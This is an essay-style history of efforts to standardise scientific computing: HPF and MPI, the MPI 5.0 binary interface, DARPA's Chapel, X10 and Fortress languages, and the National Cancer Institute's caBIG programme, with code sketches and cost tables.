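The lines that begin with !HPF$ are directives, which an ordinary Fortran compiler ignores as comments. BLOCK specifies that each processor gets one unbroken stretch of the rod, and ALIGN keeps each new temperature on the same processor as the old one. The last line updates the rod. The compiler must itself determine that the processors need to exchange the temperatures at points 500 and 501, and then generate the sends and receives.

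Supporters proposed High Performance Fortran (HPF) at a conference in late 1991 and asked Ken Kennedy of Rice University to lead the work. About 130 people came to the HPF Forum's first separate meeting, in Houston in January 1992, according to *History of High Performance Fortran (HPF)*. The Forum then met every six weeks in Dallas and published version 1.0 of the language in 1993. Kennedy and Charles Koelbel, another Forum leader, attended the Williamsburg workshop on message passing, where Kennedy chaired the panel discussion.

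HPF had some practical experience behind it from CM Fortran, a very similar language that Thinking Machines sold for its own computers. Saini (1995), writing at NASA, noted that several users had relied on CM Fortran for real work for five or six years. When Thinking Machines left the hardware business, HPF looked like the best way to rescue these users' programs. But CM Fortran ran on one company's machines, whereas the HPF Forum was asking every manufacturer to produce a compiler that would get good speed from very different hardware.

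### Why HPF was slow

A compiler can easily identify the two numbers that have to cross the middle of the rod. This kind of analysis is much harder when a program looks up a point's neighbours in a table, as simulations of irregular shapes often do, because the table's contents aren't available until the program runs. The compiler also has to track arrays passed from one part of a program to another, where the programmer may have specified a different layout. The Forum knew that some features would be difficult and defined an official subset for early compilers.

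A small change in a directive could also greatly increase communication between processors. If the programmer replaces BLOCK with CYCLIC, the compiler assigns the points to the processors in turn. With two processors, every point's neighbours are then on the other processor, and 1,000 temperatures must be sent between processors at each step instead of two. The program still gives the right answers, so the mistake is easy to miss.

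In *The Rise and Fall of High Performance Fortran*, first published in 2007, Kennedy, Koelbel and Hans Zima conceded that the language "failed to win over a broad user community" and gave four main reasons. The compilers were immature, and users lost patience with them. The language lacked features that many applications needed. Compilers handled the same program differently, so good speed on one machine did not carry over to another. Programmers also could not easily find out why a program ran slowly.

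Evidence from the time supports them. Koelbel (1993), in *High Performance Fortran Forum II*, acknowledged that manufacturers were still writing their compilers in November 1993, and that the Forum had deliberately set aside several important capabilities, including parallel input, to reach agreement. Two years later Cray had no HPF compiler of its own, although Ess (1995), in *Evaluation of HPF Products on the Cray-T3D*, could test two from other companies. Even when compilers did exist, their speed varied widely. *Finding performance bugs with the TNO HPF benchmark suite* reports differences of up to a factor of about 100 on the same test program, mostly because of how the systems stored and stepped through each processor's share of an array.

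Some people who worked with HPF compilers put more of the blame on the language. In *High Performance Fortran (HPF) history and lessons*, an online discussion among Fortran programmers, one participant recalled supporting a compiler that followed the specification faithfully, but whose customers still could not understand what happened when they passed a distributed array to another routine. If that experience was typical, better compilers would have helped less than the retrospective's first reason suggests.

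HPF worked very well for some programs. In 2002 Japanese scientists used it to run a fluid simulation called IMPACT-3D on the Earth Simulator, then the world's fastest computer, at 14.9 trillion calculations a second. That was 45 per cent of the peak speed of the processors it used, according to lecture slides by Hollingsworth (2002), and traditional HPF alone reached 39 per cent. The programmers needed only 45 lines of directives. According to JAMSTEC's *Earth Simulator(ES3) System Overview*, the operator offered HPF because the machine's main users were natural scientists who were unfamiliar with parallel programming or disliked it.

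The Earth Simulator result shows that HPF could be fast, but it came nine years after the first version and was for a program with a regular grid. It also followed years of investment in Japan, where manufacturers and users had formed an HPF association in 1997 and published extensions in 1999 that gave programmers finer control over data transfer. Most American users had given up on the language by then.

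### Why scientists adopted only MPI

The two standards make an unusually good comparison because their forums worked at almost the same time, under similar rules, with manufacturers and some of the same people taking part. MPI's open process may have been an important part of its success, as Gropp says, but it cannot explain the difference in adoption, because HPF's process was open too.

The more obvious difference is that message passing was a more mature idea. In 1992 people were already using a dozen message-passing systems, so the MPI Forum mostly had to settle details. The HPF Forum had CM Fortran and some promising research compilers, but nobody had shown that the approach would work well across different machines. The members standardised the language anyway and expected the compilers to catch up.

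Maturity was not enough, however. PVM was also portable, free and popular, and it faded. Gropp argues that a parallel-programming system must meet six requirements at once, including portability, speed and the ability to express any parallel algorithm. Gropp is not a neutral judge of MPI, but PVM's decline supports the point that portability alone was not enough. MPI could also be fast, because manufacturers tuned it for their own hardware.

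Working code also made a difference. Gropp and colleagues pointed out that by February 1996 a large community had been using MPI for over a year, while HPF compilers were "only now" becoming available. That slightly understates HPF's progress, given the products that Ess had tested, but HPF was still behind. A funder could not have closed the gap just by paying for an HPF version of MPICH, because building a good HPF compiler was still a research project. Gropp and Lusk could produce a first version of MPICH in days because p4 and Chameleon already provided most of what it needed.

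Finally, MPI was useful to programmers from the start. The sceptics at Williamsburg had said that replacing message calls was the easy part of moving a program. If so, switching to MPI took little work, and afterwards the program would run on nearly any parallel machine. HPF was meant to save much more effort, but it could do so only with a good compiler. Scientists could rearrange the messages in a slow MPI program, but with a slow HPF program they had to guess which directive might lead the compiler to produce faster code.

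Gropp thought this problem was more fundamental than the shortcomings of 1990s compilers. There are six simple ways to write matrix multiplication in Fortran for a single processor, and none is the fastest possible on a modern one. If compilers could not fix that by themselves, it was optimistic to expect them to organise thousands of processors.

MPI easily passes the test of adoption after funding. According to MPICH's website, nine of the world's ten top-ranked supercomputers used MPICH or its derivatives exclusively in June 2016. In 2025 the main supercomputing conference, SC25, still described MPI as the dominant approach. Some of HPF's ideas survived in later versions of Fortran, but HPF also made funders wary. The developers of Chapel, one of the languages DARPA later funded to improve on MPI, recall that HPF's failure made money for new languages even harder to find.

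### Version 5.0 and a thirty-year gap in the standard

The 1994 standard specified what programmers write in their source code, but not how the compiled program represents it in memory. A communicator, for instance, is a 32-bit integer in MPICH, but in Open MPI, the other leading free implementation, it is a pointer (a memory address). The same source code works with both, but a program compiled for one will not run with the other. Intel's and Cray's versions of MPI follow MPICH, while NVIDIA's, Amazon's and IBM's follow Open MPI.

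On 5 June 2025 the Forum approved MPI 5.0, whose main addition is a standard application binary interface, or ABI. The ABI fixes the representation in memory, so users can compile a program once and run it with any implementation that supports the ABI.

*MPI Application Binary Interface Standardization* (Hammond, Pérache and colleagues, 2023) explains why nobody had seriously tried to standardize the interface for so long. Supercomputers used to differ more from each other. Programmers usually built the MPI library into the program, so they had to recompile to change it anyway. And almost everyone used C or Fortran.

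Each side also had good reasons for its design. MPICH's integers are easy to convert between C and Fortran and can carry information such as the size of a data type. Open MPI's pointers let the compiler detect when a programmer supplies the wrong kind of object. Hammond and colleagues measured about 11.5 nanoseconds for looking up a size in both, although people had long believed that MPICH's integers were faster. Sending a message takes at least 500 nanoseconds, so any difference in lookup time no longer mattered.

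Meanwhile the lack of an ABI was creating more work. Scientists began to use MPI from Python, Julia and Rust, and the maintainers of the connecting software had to build and test it for each family of implementations. The maintainers of the Python package could not offer ready-built copies through Python's main package index. Scientists also began to ship programs in containers, which bundle a program with the software it needs. A container works best if it can use the MPI library already tuned for the host computer, but without an ABI that library might be incompatible. Much of the extra work fell to volunteers outside the teams that wrote MPICH and Open MPI, which probably helps to explain the delay.

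Commercial software companies often built their products for Intel's MPI, so the makers of MPICH and its relatives first reached a partial agreement, removing the small differences between their versions from about 2013. Other programmers wrote translation layers between programs and whichever MPI was installed. The Forum's ABI group then wrote code while the text was still a proposal, as Gropp and Lusk had done in 1992. Its prototype inside MPICH handled about 13.6 million short messages a second, the same as the ordinary version. An external translation layer, which would work even if implementers refused to cooperate, was about 10 per cent slower with MPICH and 1 per cent slower with Intel's MPI.

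The new interface uses pointers, as Open MPI does, but the values that represent many built-in data types contain their size, as in MPICH. In *MPI Application Binary Interface (ABI) Standardization*, Hammond (2024) told colleagues that the "architectural reasons not to" agree had gone, since two variants would cover more than 90 per cent of the machines in use.

Settling on a common ABI in 1994 would have been risky, because hardware was changing quickly and nobody knew which representation would last. But the Forum probably could have done it ten years sooner than it did, since people were arguing for one by 2005. The delay wasted a lot of maintainers' time, but it didn't stop MPI from spreading, because agreement on the source code was enough for most early users.

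Existing source code remains valid under version 5.0, but users have to recompile it once to benefit. *Moving MPI ABI ahead with Header Files* (Downs, August 2025) describes work at Los Alamos National Laboratory to add the new interface to Open MPI.

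## Chapel, X10 and Fortress: DARPA's plan for one supercomputing language

MPI made scientific programs portable, but scientists still had to work out every message themselves. In 2002 DARPA began High Productivity Computing Systems (HPCS), a programme that paid computer companies to design supercomputers that were faster and easier to program. Three companies each designed a new language for their machine. Researchers in the programme planned to have a single language that drew on all three by 2013, but nobody wrote it.

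### Five companies, then three, then two

*DARPA's HPCS Program* (Dongarra, Graybill and colleagues, 2008) traces the programme to a worry about clusters, the large groups of mass-market processors that American laboratories were buying in the late 1990s. Clusters cost less than specialised supercomputers, but they were hard to program and did not meet codebreakers' needs. In March 2002, Japan's Earth Simulator turned out to be about five times as fast as the previous record holder. DARPA wanted prototypes by the end of 2010 that could sustain two thousand trillion calculations a second, and it wanted programmers to be ten times as productive as in 2002.

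In June 2002 DARPA gave Cray, HP, IBM, SGI and Sun a year each to study ideas. In July 2003 it kept Cray, IBM and Sun for three years of research and preliminary design. In November 2006 it dropped Sun and awarded Cray and IBM nearly $500 million to build prototypes, according to *Cray, IBM, Sun Weigh In on Language*, from Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine. The sequence fits Nelson's advice, but DARPA was choosing among machines, and each language was tied to one of them.

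The companies designed languages and hardware together so that each language could use its machine's unusual features. Cray's planned computer, for example, would give every processor quick access to the whole memory, which suited a language that didn't require programmers to write messages between processors. But few scientists would learn a language that ran well on only one company's computer, so DARPA also expected the languages to run reasonably fast on ordinary clusters.

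Cray's team worried at first that a language from a single manufacturer could not succeed. Chamberlain, Choi and colleagues recall in *The State of the Chapel Union* (2013) that the team changed its mind after noticing how many successful languages had started at one company and later moved to a wider group. They also report that changes in Cray's hardware during the programme never forced a change in the language. They reasonably count this as evidence that Chapel is portable, but it also suggests that Chapel never needed to be tied to a machine.

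### The same calculation in three languages

All three languages let a program refer to any part of a large array, whichever processor's memory held it. The heated rod from the MPI example shows how they differed. In these sketches the program has already divided the rod's 1,000 points among the machine's memories. In the first two, the name Rod refers to that division. In Chapel, the update looks like this:

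```chapel
forall i in Rod[2..999] do
  TNew[i] = 0.5 * (T[i-1] + T[i+1]);
```

In X10, IBM's language, it looked roughly like this in about 2007:

```x10
finish ateach (point [i] : Rod | [2:999])
  TNew[i] = 0.5 * (future (Rod[i-1]) { T[i-1] }.force()
                 + future (Rod[i+1]) { T[i+1] }.force());
```

And in Fortress, Sun's language:

```fortress
for i <- 2:999 do
  tnew[i] := 0.5 (t[i-1] + t[i+1])
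end
```

The Chapel loop runs each step on the processor that holds the point. If a neighbour's temperature is in another memory, Chapel fetches it without extra code. X10 calls each section of memory a place. Its *ateach* starts a task at each point's place, *future* requests the temperature from the neighbour's place, and *force* waits for the result. In Fortress an ordinary loop is parallel by default, and libraries determine where the array is stored.

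Some of these differences were superficial. The teams could easily have agreed on one word for a parallel loop. Fortress programs could look like printed mathematics, with subscripts and no multiplication signs, but programmers typed plain characters and a tool called Fortify did the typesetting, according to the developers' announcement on The Types Forum, a mailing list. A merged language could have included that tool or left it out.

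The languages could often do the same jobs, too. *High Productivity Language Systems* (Shet, Elwasif and colleagues, 2007) compared them on a step from quantum chemistry in which some pieces of work take much longer than others, so the program has to share out the work as it runs. The paper considered four ways of sharing it. Chapel and Fortress had features for all four, and X10 for three.

The disagreement about locality, meaning where data is stored and who controls that, was much harder to resolve. A processor reads its own memory far faster than another processor's. In the X10 sketch, a programmer can see each request that might leave the processor. In Chapel, the programmer decides where the data goes, but a slow read looks the same as a fast one. In Fortress, the programmer could only offer guidance, and the system might move the data later. Shet and colleagues asked how programmers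 would then predict a program's speed. IBM eventually added a shorthand that hid X10's requests, which narrowed the gap with Chapel, but a merged language would still have needed one rule about what programmers can see and control.

The same problem affected atomic blocks, which are stretches of code that must run without interference from other tasks. X10 confined each block to one place, so a single lock per place was enough to protect it. Fortress let a program abandon a block halfway through. Combining the two would have meant giving up X10's single lock per place or some of Fortress's freedom to abandon blocks.

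The languages also had different foundations. X10 extended Java, so IBM could adapt its existing Java tools. Cray designed Chapel from scratch. Sun wanted Fortress to be a framework for experiments, in which libraries supplied many features and users could define much of the language themselves. Dongarra and colleagues wrote that the companies were "not designing three versions of the same type of object". Such differences are harder for a committee to settle than the choice of a keyword, because one language cannot easily both extend Java and be designed from scratch.

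### The plan for a single language

Douglass Post, chief scientist of the Defense Department's supercomputing modernisation programme, told Hemsoth (2006), in *HPCS*, why the languages should be merged. He said a new language needed users in order to mature, but nobody would use it until it was mature. A big scientific program could last 30 years, and its developers could not risk spending five or ten of those years writing in a language that might disappear, as High Performance Fortran had. One language backed by several manufacturers would be safer than three separate ones. DARPA had therefore asked Ewing Lusk, who had helped write MPICH, to plan how to combine them.

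In July 2006 Lusk and others brought the three companies, potential users and government funders together at Oak Ridge. The organizers wanted a way of "selecting among" the languages "or merging them", according to the invitation, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *HPCS Language Workshop* (2006). The participants decided it was too early for either, because the languages were unfinished and they thought the variety was still doing more good than harm. They proposed a schedule instead, which Lusk and Katherine Yelick of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory set out in a 2007 paper and again in the history they wrote with Dongarra and colleagues.

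| Proposed step | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Companies freeze their syntax and show competitive speed on a benchmark | End of 2007 | Chapel first ran across several memories in July 2007, and its designers were still revising it in 2013 |
| Companies improve speed while scientists try the languages on real problems | 2008–2010 | Sun had lost its DARPA funding, and Chapel was still too slow to replace most demanding MPI programs in 2013 |
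| A forum like MPI's designs one new language | 2010–2011 | The forum did not produce a language |
| Manufacturers and open-source developers have working versions | 2013 | There was no merged language to implement |

It was never clear who would pay for all this work. DARPA funded the small academic group that compared the languages, but its large contracts were for prototype computers. *Workshop on Programming Languages for High Performance Computing (HPCWPL) Final Report* (Murphy, 2007) describes a December 2006 workshop where someone asked the companies when their languages would run large applications as fast as MPI. The companies replied that it depended on adoption. Their proposals for the final phase included no money for such applications, partly because they expected a consortium to take over the language work after 2007. The published schedule did not name a funder for a consortium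 or a forum.

The timing was also uncertain. Dr. Dobb's reported that DARPA might choose one language or a hybrid in about 18 months, around the middle of 2008. The Oak Ridge schedule put the merger at least two years later. When the forum was supposed to be starting, Strout (2010) reviewed Lusk and Yelick's paper for a university course and called its account of the languages' future "vague" (*Review of Languages for High-Productivity Computing*).

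All three companies told the December workshop that a single language was a sensible idea. Saying so committed them to nothing, but carrying it out would have required each to give up some of its design decisions, and Conway observed that groups avoid such compromises. IBM and Cray were also competing to sell computers, and after November 2006 DARPA had no contract with Sun that it could use to persuade the company.

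The plan copied the MPI Forum's procedure, but the HPCS languages, unlike the libraries behind MPI, had few users who could ask for a merger or settle an argument from experience. In 2008 DARPA could only have chosen between prototypes, and *Exploring HPCS Languages in Scientific Computing*, an Oak Ridge study, found the languages too immature for a comprehensive evaluation.

### Criticism and defence

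Marc Snir of the University of Illinois, who had helped develop MPI, told Dr. Dobb's that the languages were "still in a primitive state" and that there was no evidence scientists would accept them. Snir also thought the language was a small part of the problem. Programmers needed libraries, debuggers and tools for finding out why a program was slow, and the new language had to work with their existing software.

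Murphy's report, from Sandia National Laboratories, went further and recommended against starting with a new language. The US Energy Department's laboratories had spent billions of dollars on existing programs, so Murphy preferred small extensions to languages that people already knew, and regretted that manufacturers had not properly supported two of them, Co-Array Fortran and Unified Parallel C. Sandia's needs were unusual, as Murphy acknowledged, because its programmers were experts using very expensive machines and cared more about how fast their programs ran than how quickly they could write them. But the advice was at least partly right, since the coarray features later became part of standard Fortran.

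DARPA's own researchers had found reasons for caution when they studied large scientific software projects. Developers did not change their main language once they had chosen it, and they saw outside tools as a major risk. Dongarra and colleagues also listed Ada as a warning.

Post defended the programme because it studied how scientists actually worked and tried to measure their productivity. Without such a measure, Post argued, laboratories would keep buying whichever machine did best on a standard speed test, however hard it was to program. Post spoke as an insider, having joined the team doing this research. Jack Dongarra, another MPI developer, agreed that MPI would be too complicated for the huge machines to come. That was a good reason to look for something better, but it did not address Snir's point about everything else a language needs.

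### Fortress and X10

DARPA stopped funding Fortress in November 2006, when it dropped Sun's machine. Sun continued the project, as did Oracle after buying Sun, according to TahawulTech's *Oracle ends HPC project after a decade*. Guy Steele, who led the design, announced the end of the project in July 2012. In *Fortress Wrapping Up*, Steele (2012) considered the effort worthwhile but described severe trouble with the compiler. The team was trying to run Fortress on the Java virtual machine, the software layer that runs Java programs. Steele wrote that neither it nor any other virtual machine of the time could properly support Fortress's ambitious system of data types. A merger with the Java-based X10 might well have met the same problem.

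X10 lasted longer with DARPA's support because IBM stayed in the programme. In 2008, a joint entry by X10 and Unified Parallel C tied with Chapel and Matlab for the most elegant language prize at a supercomputing competition. X10 then faded. It had probably depended too much on IBM to survive without the company's interest. Bradford Chamberlain, who leads the Chapel project, reprinted an old series of articles with new comments in Chapel's *Myths About Scalable Parallel Programming Languages* (2025). The comments mention X10, High Performance Fortran and Fortress as examples of a kind of project that few groups still attempt.

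### Chapel after DARPA

The Chapel team finished its last piece of work for DARPA in October 2012. The language had attracted some outside interest, with about 6,100 downloads by the following spring, but Chamberlain and colleagues acknowledged that the team had written code in a hurry to meet the programme's milestones. Programs gradually used up memory when they handled text, and large arrays had a similar fault. These faults had mattered little in the demonstrations, which needed text for little more than file names and error messages and kept their large arrays until the program ended.

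The milestones had also left out calculations like the heated rod, which programmers call stencils. Stencils are among the most common calculations in science, but Chapel was slow at them. The team had decided to get the language's features right first and make it fast later. In 2013 they still defended that choice, but acknowledged that more attention to speed might have won over more supercomputer users.

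Cray kept funding the work, as did Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) after it bought Cray in 2019. Chapel became much more usable. Its developers promised to keep its main features stable from version 2.0, released in 2024, and the language now runs on graphics processors as well as ordinary ones. *Reflections on 30 Years of HPC Programming* (Chamberlain, 2025) lists users at universities, companies and the US Defense Department. A team in Montreal simulates the flow of air around aircraft with more than 100,000 lines of Chapel. A program of about 300 lines maps coral reefs from images, and its author reports that it runs 10,000 times faster than before, partly because of a better algorithm.

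These users have no stake in DARPA's programme, but they are a small part of the field. Chamberlain concedes that supercomputing has not broadly adopted any new language in 30 years. An article on Chapel's blog partly blames funders for preferring new hardware to software and rarely supporting software beyond the research stage. Chamberlain stands to benefit from that argument, but Chapel's finances are evidence for it.

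In 2025 HPE began handing Chapel over to the High Performance Software Foundation (HPSF), part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. HPSF's technical committee had approved the move by February, according to Chapel's newsletter (2025), and HPSF announced it in November. The move changed the project's governance more than its funding. According to its application to HPSF, Chapel had had more than 200 contributors over the years, but only about 25 to 35 for each quarterly release, most of them from HPE or Cray. In an appeal on Chapel's website (2026), the steering committee warned that it expected to do only maintenance from autumn 2026 unless it found new funding or developers.

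### Does one survivor count as convergence?

Chapel is the only one of the three languages that people still develop, but DARPA never judged it to be the best. DARPA rejected Sun's computer, which ended its funding for Fortress, and kept both Cray and IBM in the program. After that, each language's future depended on how long its company was willing to pay for it. Chapel outlasted the others through attrition rather than convergence. IBM did not adopt it, and most scientists kept using MPI.

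Chapel is a modest success when judged by adoption after DARPA's funding ended. People outside the funded teams have used it for more than a decade since then, which Fortress did not achieve. But Chapel depended on one company for nearly all of that time and did not become the common language DARPA wanted.

The MPI Forum had merged far more designs, but these companies disagreed about more basic things. The Oak Ridge workshop proposed a shared library underneath the languages for moving data between processors, which would have required less agreement than a single language. Chapel's standard version ended up using such a library, GASNet, which already existed in 2006 and was also used by other parallel languages. Chapel's developers could share that layer with them without agreeing on what a program should look like.

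## caBIG: the US cancer institute's shared software for research centres

Chapel could share a layer for moving data with other languages because they all already needed to move data. Cancer laboratories, by contrast, rarely connected their systems even within one centre when the US National Cancer Institute began building a shared network for cancer centres in 2004. The Cancer Biomedical Informatics Grid (caBIG) cost at least $350 million over seven years. Its standards for describing data spread widely, but few centres used its network.

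At the time, the institute supported about 60 designated cancer centres. A researcher studying why a drug works for only some patients may need trial records, tissue samples, scans and genetic measurements, often from several centres because no single one has enough suitable patients. Each centre, and often each laboratory, kept such data in its own software and used its own terms for them. According to the National Cancer Institute's *The caBIG™ Pilot Phase Report* (2007), caBIG aimed to create a "worldwide web of cancer research" in which any centre could find and use another's data.

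### Nearly every centre and nearly every problem

Between July 2003 and January 2004, staff from the institute and its main contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, visited 49 centres to ask what they lacked. The centres most often named software for managing clinical data and people to run it, and also listed tools for sharing data. All 49 submitted ideas for projects. The institute had planned to work with 10 to 15 centres, but decided to include as many as possible. It also considered concentrating on a few tools in one or two areas, such as clinical trials or imaging, but rejected this because it wanted to connect the whole research process.

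The pilot cost about $20 million a year. The National Cancer Institute organised the work into "workspaces", groups that each covered one subject. An institute newsletter from March 2004 lists the first five: clinical trials, research on genes and proteins, tissue banks, vocabularies, and software architecture. Some centres joined as developers, who wrote or adapted tools under contract, and others as adopters, who tested them. The workspaces held 182 teleconferences in the first year and almost 500 in each of the next two.

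The institute intended to adapt existing software where it could. For example, it paid the Broad Institute to adapt GenePattern, an established program for analysing genomic data, to work with caBIG. But it also commissioned many new tools, and by 2011 there were more than 70. The programme had a common interface and contractors to integrate its tools, but it kept adding to their work by introducing more tools.

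### How a tissue sample got onto the network

*The CAP cancer protocols*, a case study of putting pathologists' checklists into caBIG's format, separates two problems. Computers have to be able to exchange information, and the one that receives it has to be able to interpret it. In this invented example, two centres each hold a sample from a tumour in the left breast:

```text
Centre A:     SITE  = "L BR"
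Centre B:     topog = "breast, left"
Shared form:  Specimen.anatomicSite = Breast
              Specimen.side         = Left
```

To offer its samples in the shared form, centre A had to do five things:

1. Look up "breast" and "left" in the institute's thesaurus, the Enterprise Vocabulary Services, so that both centres used the same term for the same thing.
2. Draw an information model, a diagram of the kinds of things in its database, such as patients and specimens, and the attributes of each.
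3. Register every attribute in the caDSR, a public registry of data elements. An entry for "side", for instance, would define the term and list the permitted values. If another centre had already registered a suitable element, centre A could reuse it.
4. Write an interface through which outside programs could request specimens in the form the model described. The institute supplied a toolkit for this, which *The caCORE Software Development Kit* describes.
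5. Turn that interface into a service on caGrid, the network layer, and decide who could use it.

caGrid used existing software for linking computers at different institutions. Each centre kept its data on its own machines and controlled access to it. In principle, a researcher could send one request for left-breast samples to every connected centre and get answers that a program could combine.

The programme graded software by how much of this work its developers had done. *Development of the Lymphoma Enterprise Architecture Database* describes four levels:

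| Level | What the software had to offer |
|---|---|
| Legacy | No connection to outside systems |
| Bronze | A public, documented interface through which other programs can get the data |
| Silver | An interface based on an information model, with registered data elements and shared vocabulary; ready for caGrid |
| Gold | A full caGrid service; the criteria were still unfinished in 2007 |

Some developers did the Silver work without an immediate need for it. *An Application of a Service-oriented System to Support ArrayAnnotation* describes a tool for designing custom chips that measure chemical changes to DNA. Its developers followed the guidelines partly so that other caBIG programs could connect to it in future, and partly to demonstrate the caBIG tools. *cPath* describes a database of biological pathways that met caBIG's requirements and went through testing at Oregon Health & Science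 University. Its web service had handled more than 537,000 queries, but most came through a plug-in for one popular program, Cytoscape, whose users needed only that direct link between the two programs.

Installing the tools was a large job for a cancer centre. Goldberg (2011), in the specialist newsletter *The Cancer Letter*, described the University of Arkansas centre, the only one in the country that used caBIG's entire suite for clinical trials. In 2006 its investigators were keeping patient data in spreadsheets on their laptops, so it had no older system to replace. The software was free, but each tool took up to a year of work and the finished systems needed a staff of 15. Cheryl Lane, who ran the centre's research computing, thought the institute's plan was logical but said the tools it released were "not really ready".

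### The 2011 assessment

Harold Varmus became director of the National Cancer Institute in July 2010 and began reviewing its largest programmes. That November, the institute's Board of Scientific Advisors set up an eight-member working group, chaired by Andrea Califano of Columbia University, which produced *An Assessment of the Impact of the NCI Cancer Biomedical Informatics Grid* (2011). The group spent a day with caBIG's leaders and contractors, then interviewed 59 people at 46 institutions, including directors of cancer centres, computing managers, researchers and sellers of rival software. Supporters and critics made many of the same points. The group relied on interviews and the programme's own usage figures, but an earlier, larger survey had similar findings. In 2008–09, only 5 of the 37 institutions that reported using software to manage clinical trials were using caBIG's.

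The annual budget had grown from about $15 million in 2004 to more than $47 million in 2010, and the government's economic stimulus had added another $87–100 million. Managing the contracts had cost at least $60 million, enough to give every centre $200,000 a year for five years towards software licences. The group could not work out each tool's exact cost because the programme's figures were inconsistent. Its own report gives two figures for caGrid and puts the clinical trials suite at $50 million or more, while the National Cancer Institute's *Board of Scientific Advisors Minutes of Meeting* (2011) record about $100 million for the suite.

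| Tool | Purpose | Reported cost | Use in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| caTissue | Tracking tissue samples | About $5 million | The most widely adopted research tool, often after local changes |
| GenePattern | Analysing genomic data | $1.8 million to adapt | Drew the most praise of 32 laboratory research tools |
| caArray | Storing measurements of gene activity | $9.3 million | About a dozen serious users |
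| caGrid | Connecting centres | $8.9 or $9.8 million | Infrastructure tools in regular use at 7 of 51 centres |
| Clinical trials suite | Running trials and recording their data | At least $50 million | In regular use at 8 of 51 centres |

The most successful research tools had mostly started in universities, before or outside caBIG, and had cost less than the ones it commissioned from scratch. caArray competed with free and commercial products that people found easier to use, and researchers were already moving from the microarray chips it supported to newer sequencing methods. Users of the trials suite complained of bugs, missing features and having to install modules they didn't need. Of the fifteen centres that signed up in 2004 to develop or test the trials tools, only three were using any of them regularly by 2011. The University of Chicago had helped build caGrid but did not use it.

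Some centres may have kept quiet about these problems because caBIG was paying them. The institute funded "deployment leads" to promote and install the tools, and some of these leads spent part of their time on their centre's general computing, so a centre that complained risked losing a useful employee.

The compatibility levels were also no longer very informative. Scientists on The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large project to catalogue the genetic changes in tumours, had to make their tools compatible. They could reach Bronze just by documenting an interface, and few if any then shared data through caGrid. Software companies complained that they could not get above Bronze because nobody had defined how to certify their products at a higher level, while caBIG labelled its own caTissue Silver without formal certification. The contractors who helped run the programme also developed software for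 it, so the companies had reason to doubt that the grading was fair.

The working group made ten recommendations. It wanted the institute to halt most software development immediately, start no new projects for a year, audit the budget and appoint independent overseers. It exempted maintenance of caTissue, caArray and the imaging tools, along with trials that already depended on caBIG, and proposed a one-year extension for academic developers. In the longer term, it wanted the institute to stop making its own brand of software, return to setting standards, put projects through normal scientific review and make data sharing a condition of grants. Seven of the eight members worked in academic or public research, which may have made them readier to trust academic developers than contractors. The difference in adoption supports their view, although they noted that not every academic tool had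 succeeded.

### The defence, and the parts that worked

Kenneth Buetow, who led caBIG, told Goldberg that 56 of the 65 designated centres were using it, as were organisations in 15 countries. He argued that nobody should expect a centre to use everything, because caBIG was modular and centres had different needs. This is a fair answer to anyone who counts only centres with the full suite, but Buetow's count included centres that used a single tool, and caBIG was paying for deployment leads at 56 centres. The working group also warned that the programme's figures might overstate real use.

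The standards are the better defence of caBIG. Small groups had each promoted their own before the programme brought them together. Most of the software that centres used to manage trials, including commercial products from Oracle and Velos, came to incorporate caBIG's vocabularies, and makers of medical imaging workstations were adopting its format for notes on scans. Interviewees still complained that the standards process was slow and that technologists ran it without enough help from researchers. But Daniel Masys, who chaired the new oversight committee, said in The ASCO Post's *Lessons Learned from caBIG* that "caBIG really works", referring especially to the standards for exchanging data.

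### From caBIG to data commons

The board accepted the report unanimously on 1 March 2011. By June the National Cancer Institute had cut caBIG's regular budget for that year from $45 million to $33 million and its stimulus money from $103 million to $43 million, according to the institute's *caBIG® Program Update* (2011). The institute planned to hand the tools to outside open-source communities. In March 2012 the interim head of its informatics centre still insisted that "caBIG is continuing to operate" (Proffitt, *Future Under Review for caBIG and NCI's Informatics Strategy*, 2012). Two months later the institute replaced caBIG with the National Cancer Informatics Program.

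Several parts of caBIG outlived the programme. caTissue became OpenSpecimen, which a private company develops, and GenePattern continued as it had before caBIG. Most of the scans in caBIG's image archive moved to The Cancer Imaging Archive, a single public collection. The thesaurus and the caDSR also survived.

The institute's later Genomic Data Commons, which the University of Chicago built and which opened in 2016, reversed caBIG's design by holding data centrally instead of leaving it at each centre. Its staff process genetic sequences from different projects in the same way, and contributing laboratories do not have to run a service for outsiders to query. Companion services let researchers analyse the data on rented computers without downloading it. Since 2015 the National Institutes of Health, the cancer institute's parent agency, has also required researchers it funds to share large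 genomic data sets, much as the working group had suggested. Central storage means that centres give up some control, and it suits research data better than a hospital's everyday patient records, so it solves only part of the problem caBIG took on.

### Why so few centres connected

A centre that joined caGrid had to do the work of joining straight away, but it benefited only if other centres had already shared data it wanted. Early members therefore got very little. MPI avoided this problem because a program became portable as soon as its author adopted the standard. One interviewee said caGrid was of little use partly because it held little data, and another said their centre did not really want to share data. The institute's payments persuaded centres to install the tools, but also made it harder to tell whether anyone wanted the tools.

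This explanation also fits the successes. caTissue helped a single centre combine its scattered tissue collections even if no other centre used it, although an institute mandate and extra money also helped it spread. Many centres got the data standards in products they were buying anyway.

The clinical trials suite, which a centre could have used alone, failed for a different reason. It had to compete with commercial systems, and by 2011, 60 to 70 per cent of the centres used one of two, OnCore or Velos. Free software saved a centre only the licence fee, which was small compared with the cost of training nurses and data managers and connecting the system to hospital records.

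The programme's ambition, which critics also blamed, explains only part of its failure. Trying to solve every problem at once wasted money and left many tools unfinished. But a programme that had built only caGrid would still have had a nearly empty network, and caArray failed even though it had one clear purpose.

The institute consulted users through visits to 49 centres and hundreds of teleconferences, but users had little power to stop a project. The centres' most urgent request was for clinical data software, yet those tools lagged well behind the ones for tissue and molecular data. The centres had also asked for ways to share data, but this was easy to request because someone else was paying.

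The technology was partly to blame. caGrid needed experts in the Java programming language, had no graphical interface for basic administration and kept changing. It lost some centres that wanted to share data because they found other systems easier. A simpler network would have attracted more of these centres, but it would not have persuaded reluctant ones or removed the ethical and legal limits on sharing patients' records.

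Poor oversight best explains why the programme lasted so long. Its contractors chose subcontractors without the outside scientific review that the institute normally required, and interviewees thought the contractors understood technology better than cancer research. By late 2007, a review commissioned by the institute had already found that developers paid too little attention to users and too often released faulty software. The institute added technical support and expanded the programme. Independent reviewers might have asked much earlier which scientific question needed caGrid.

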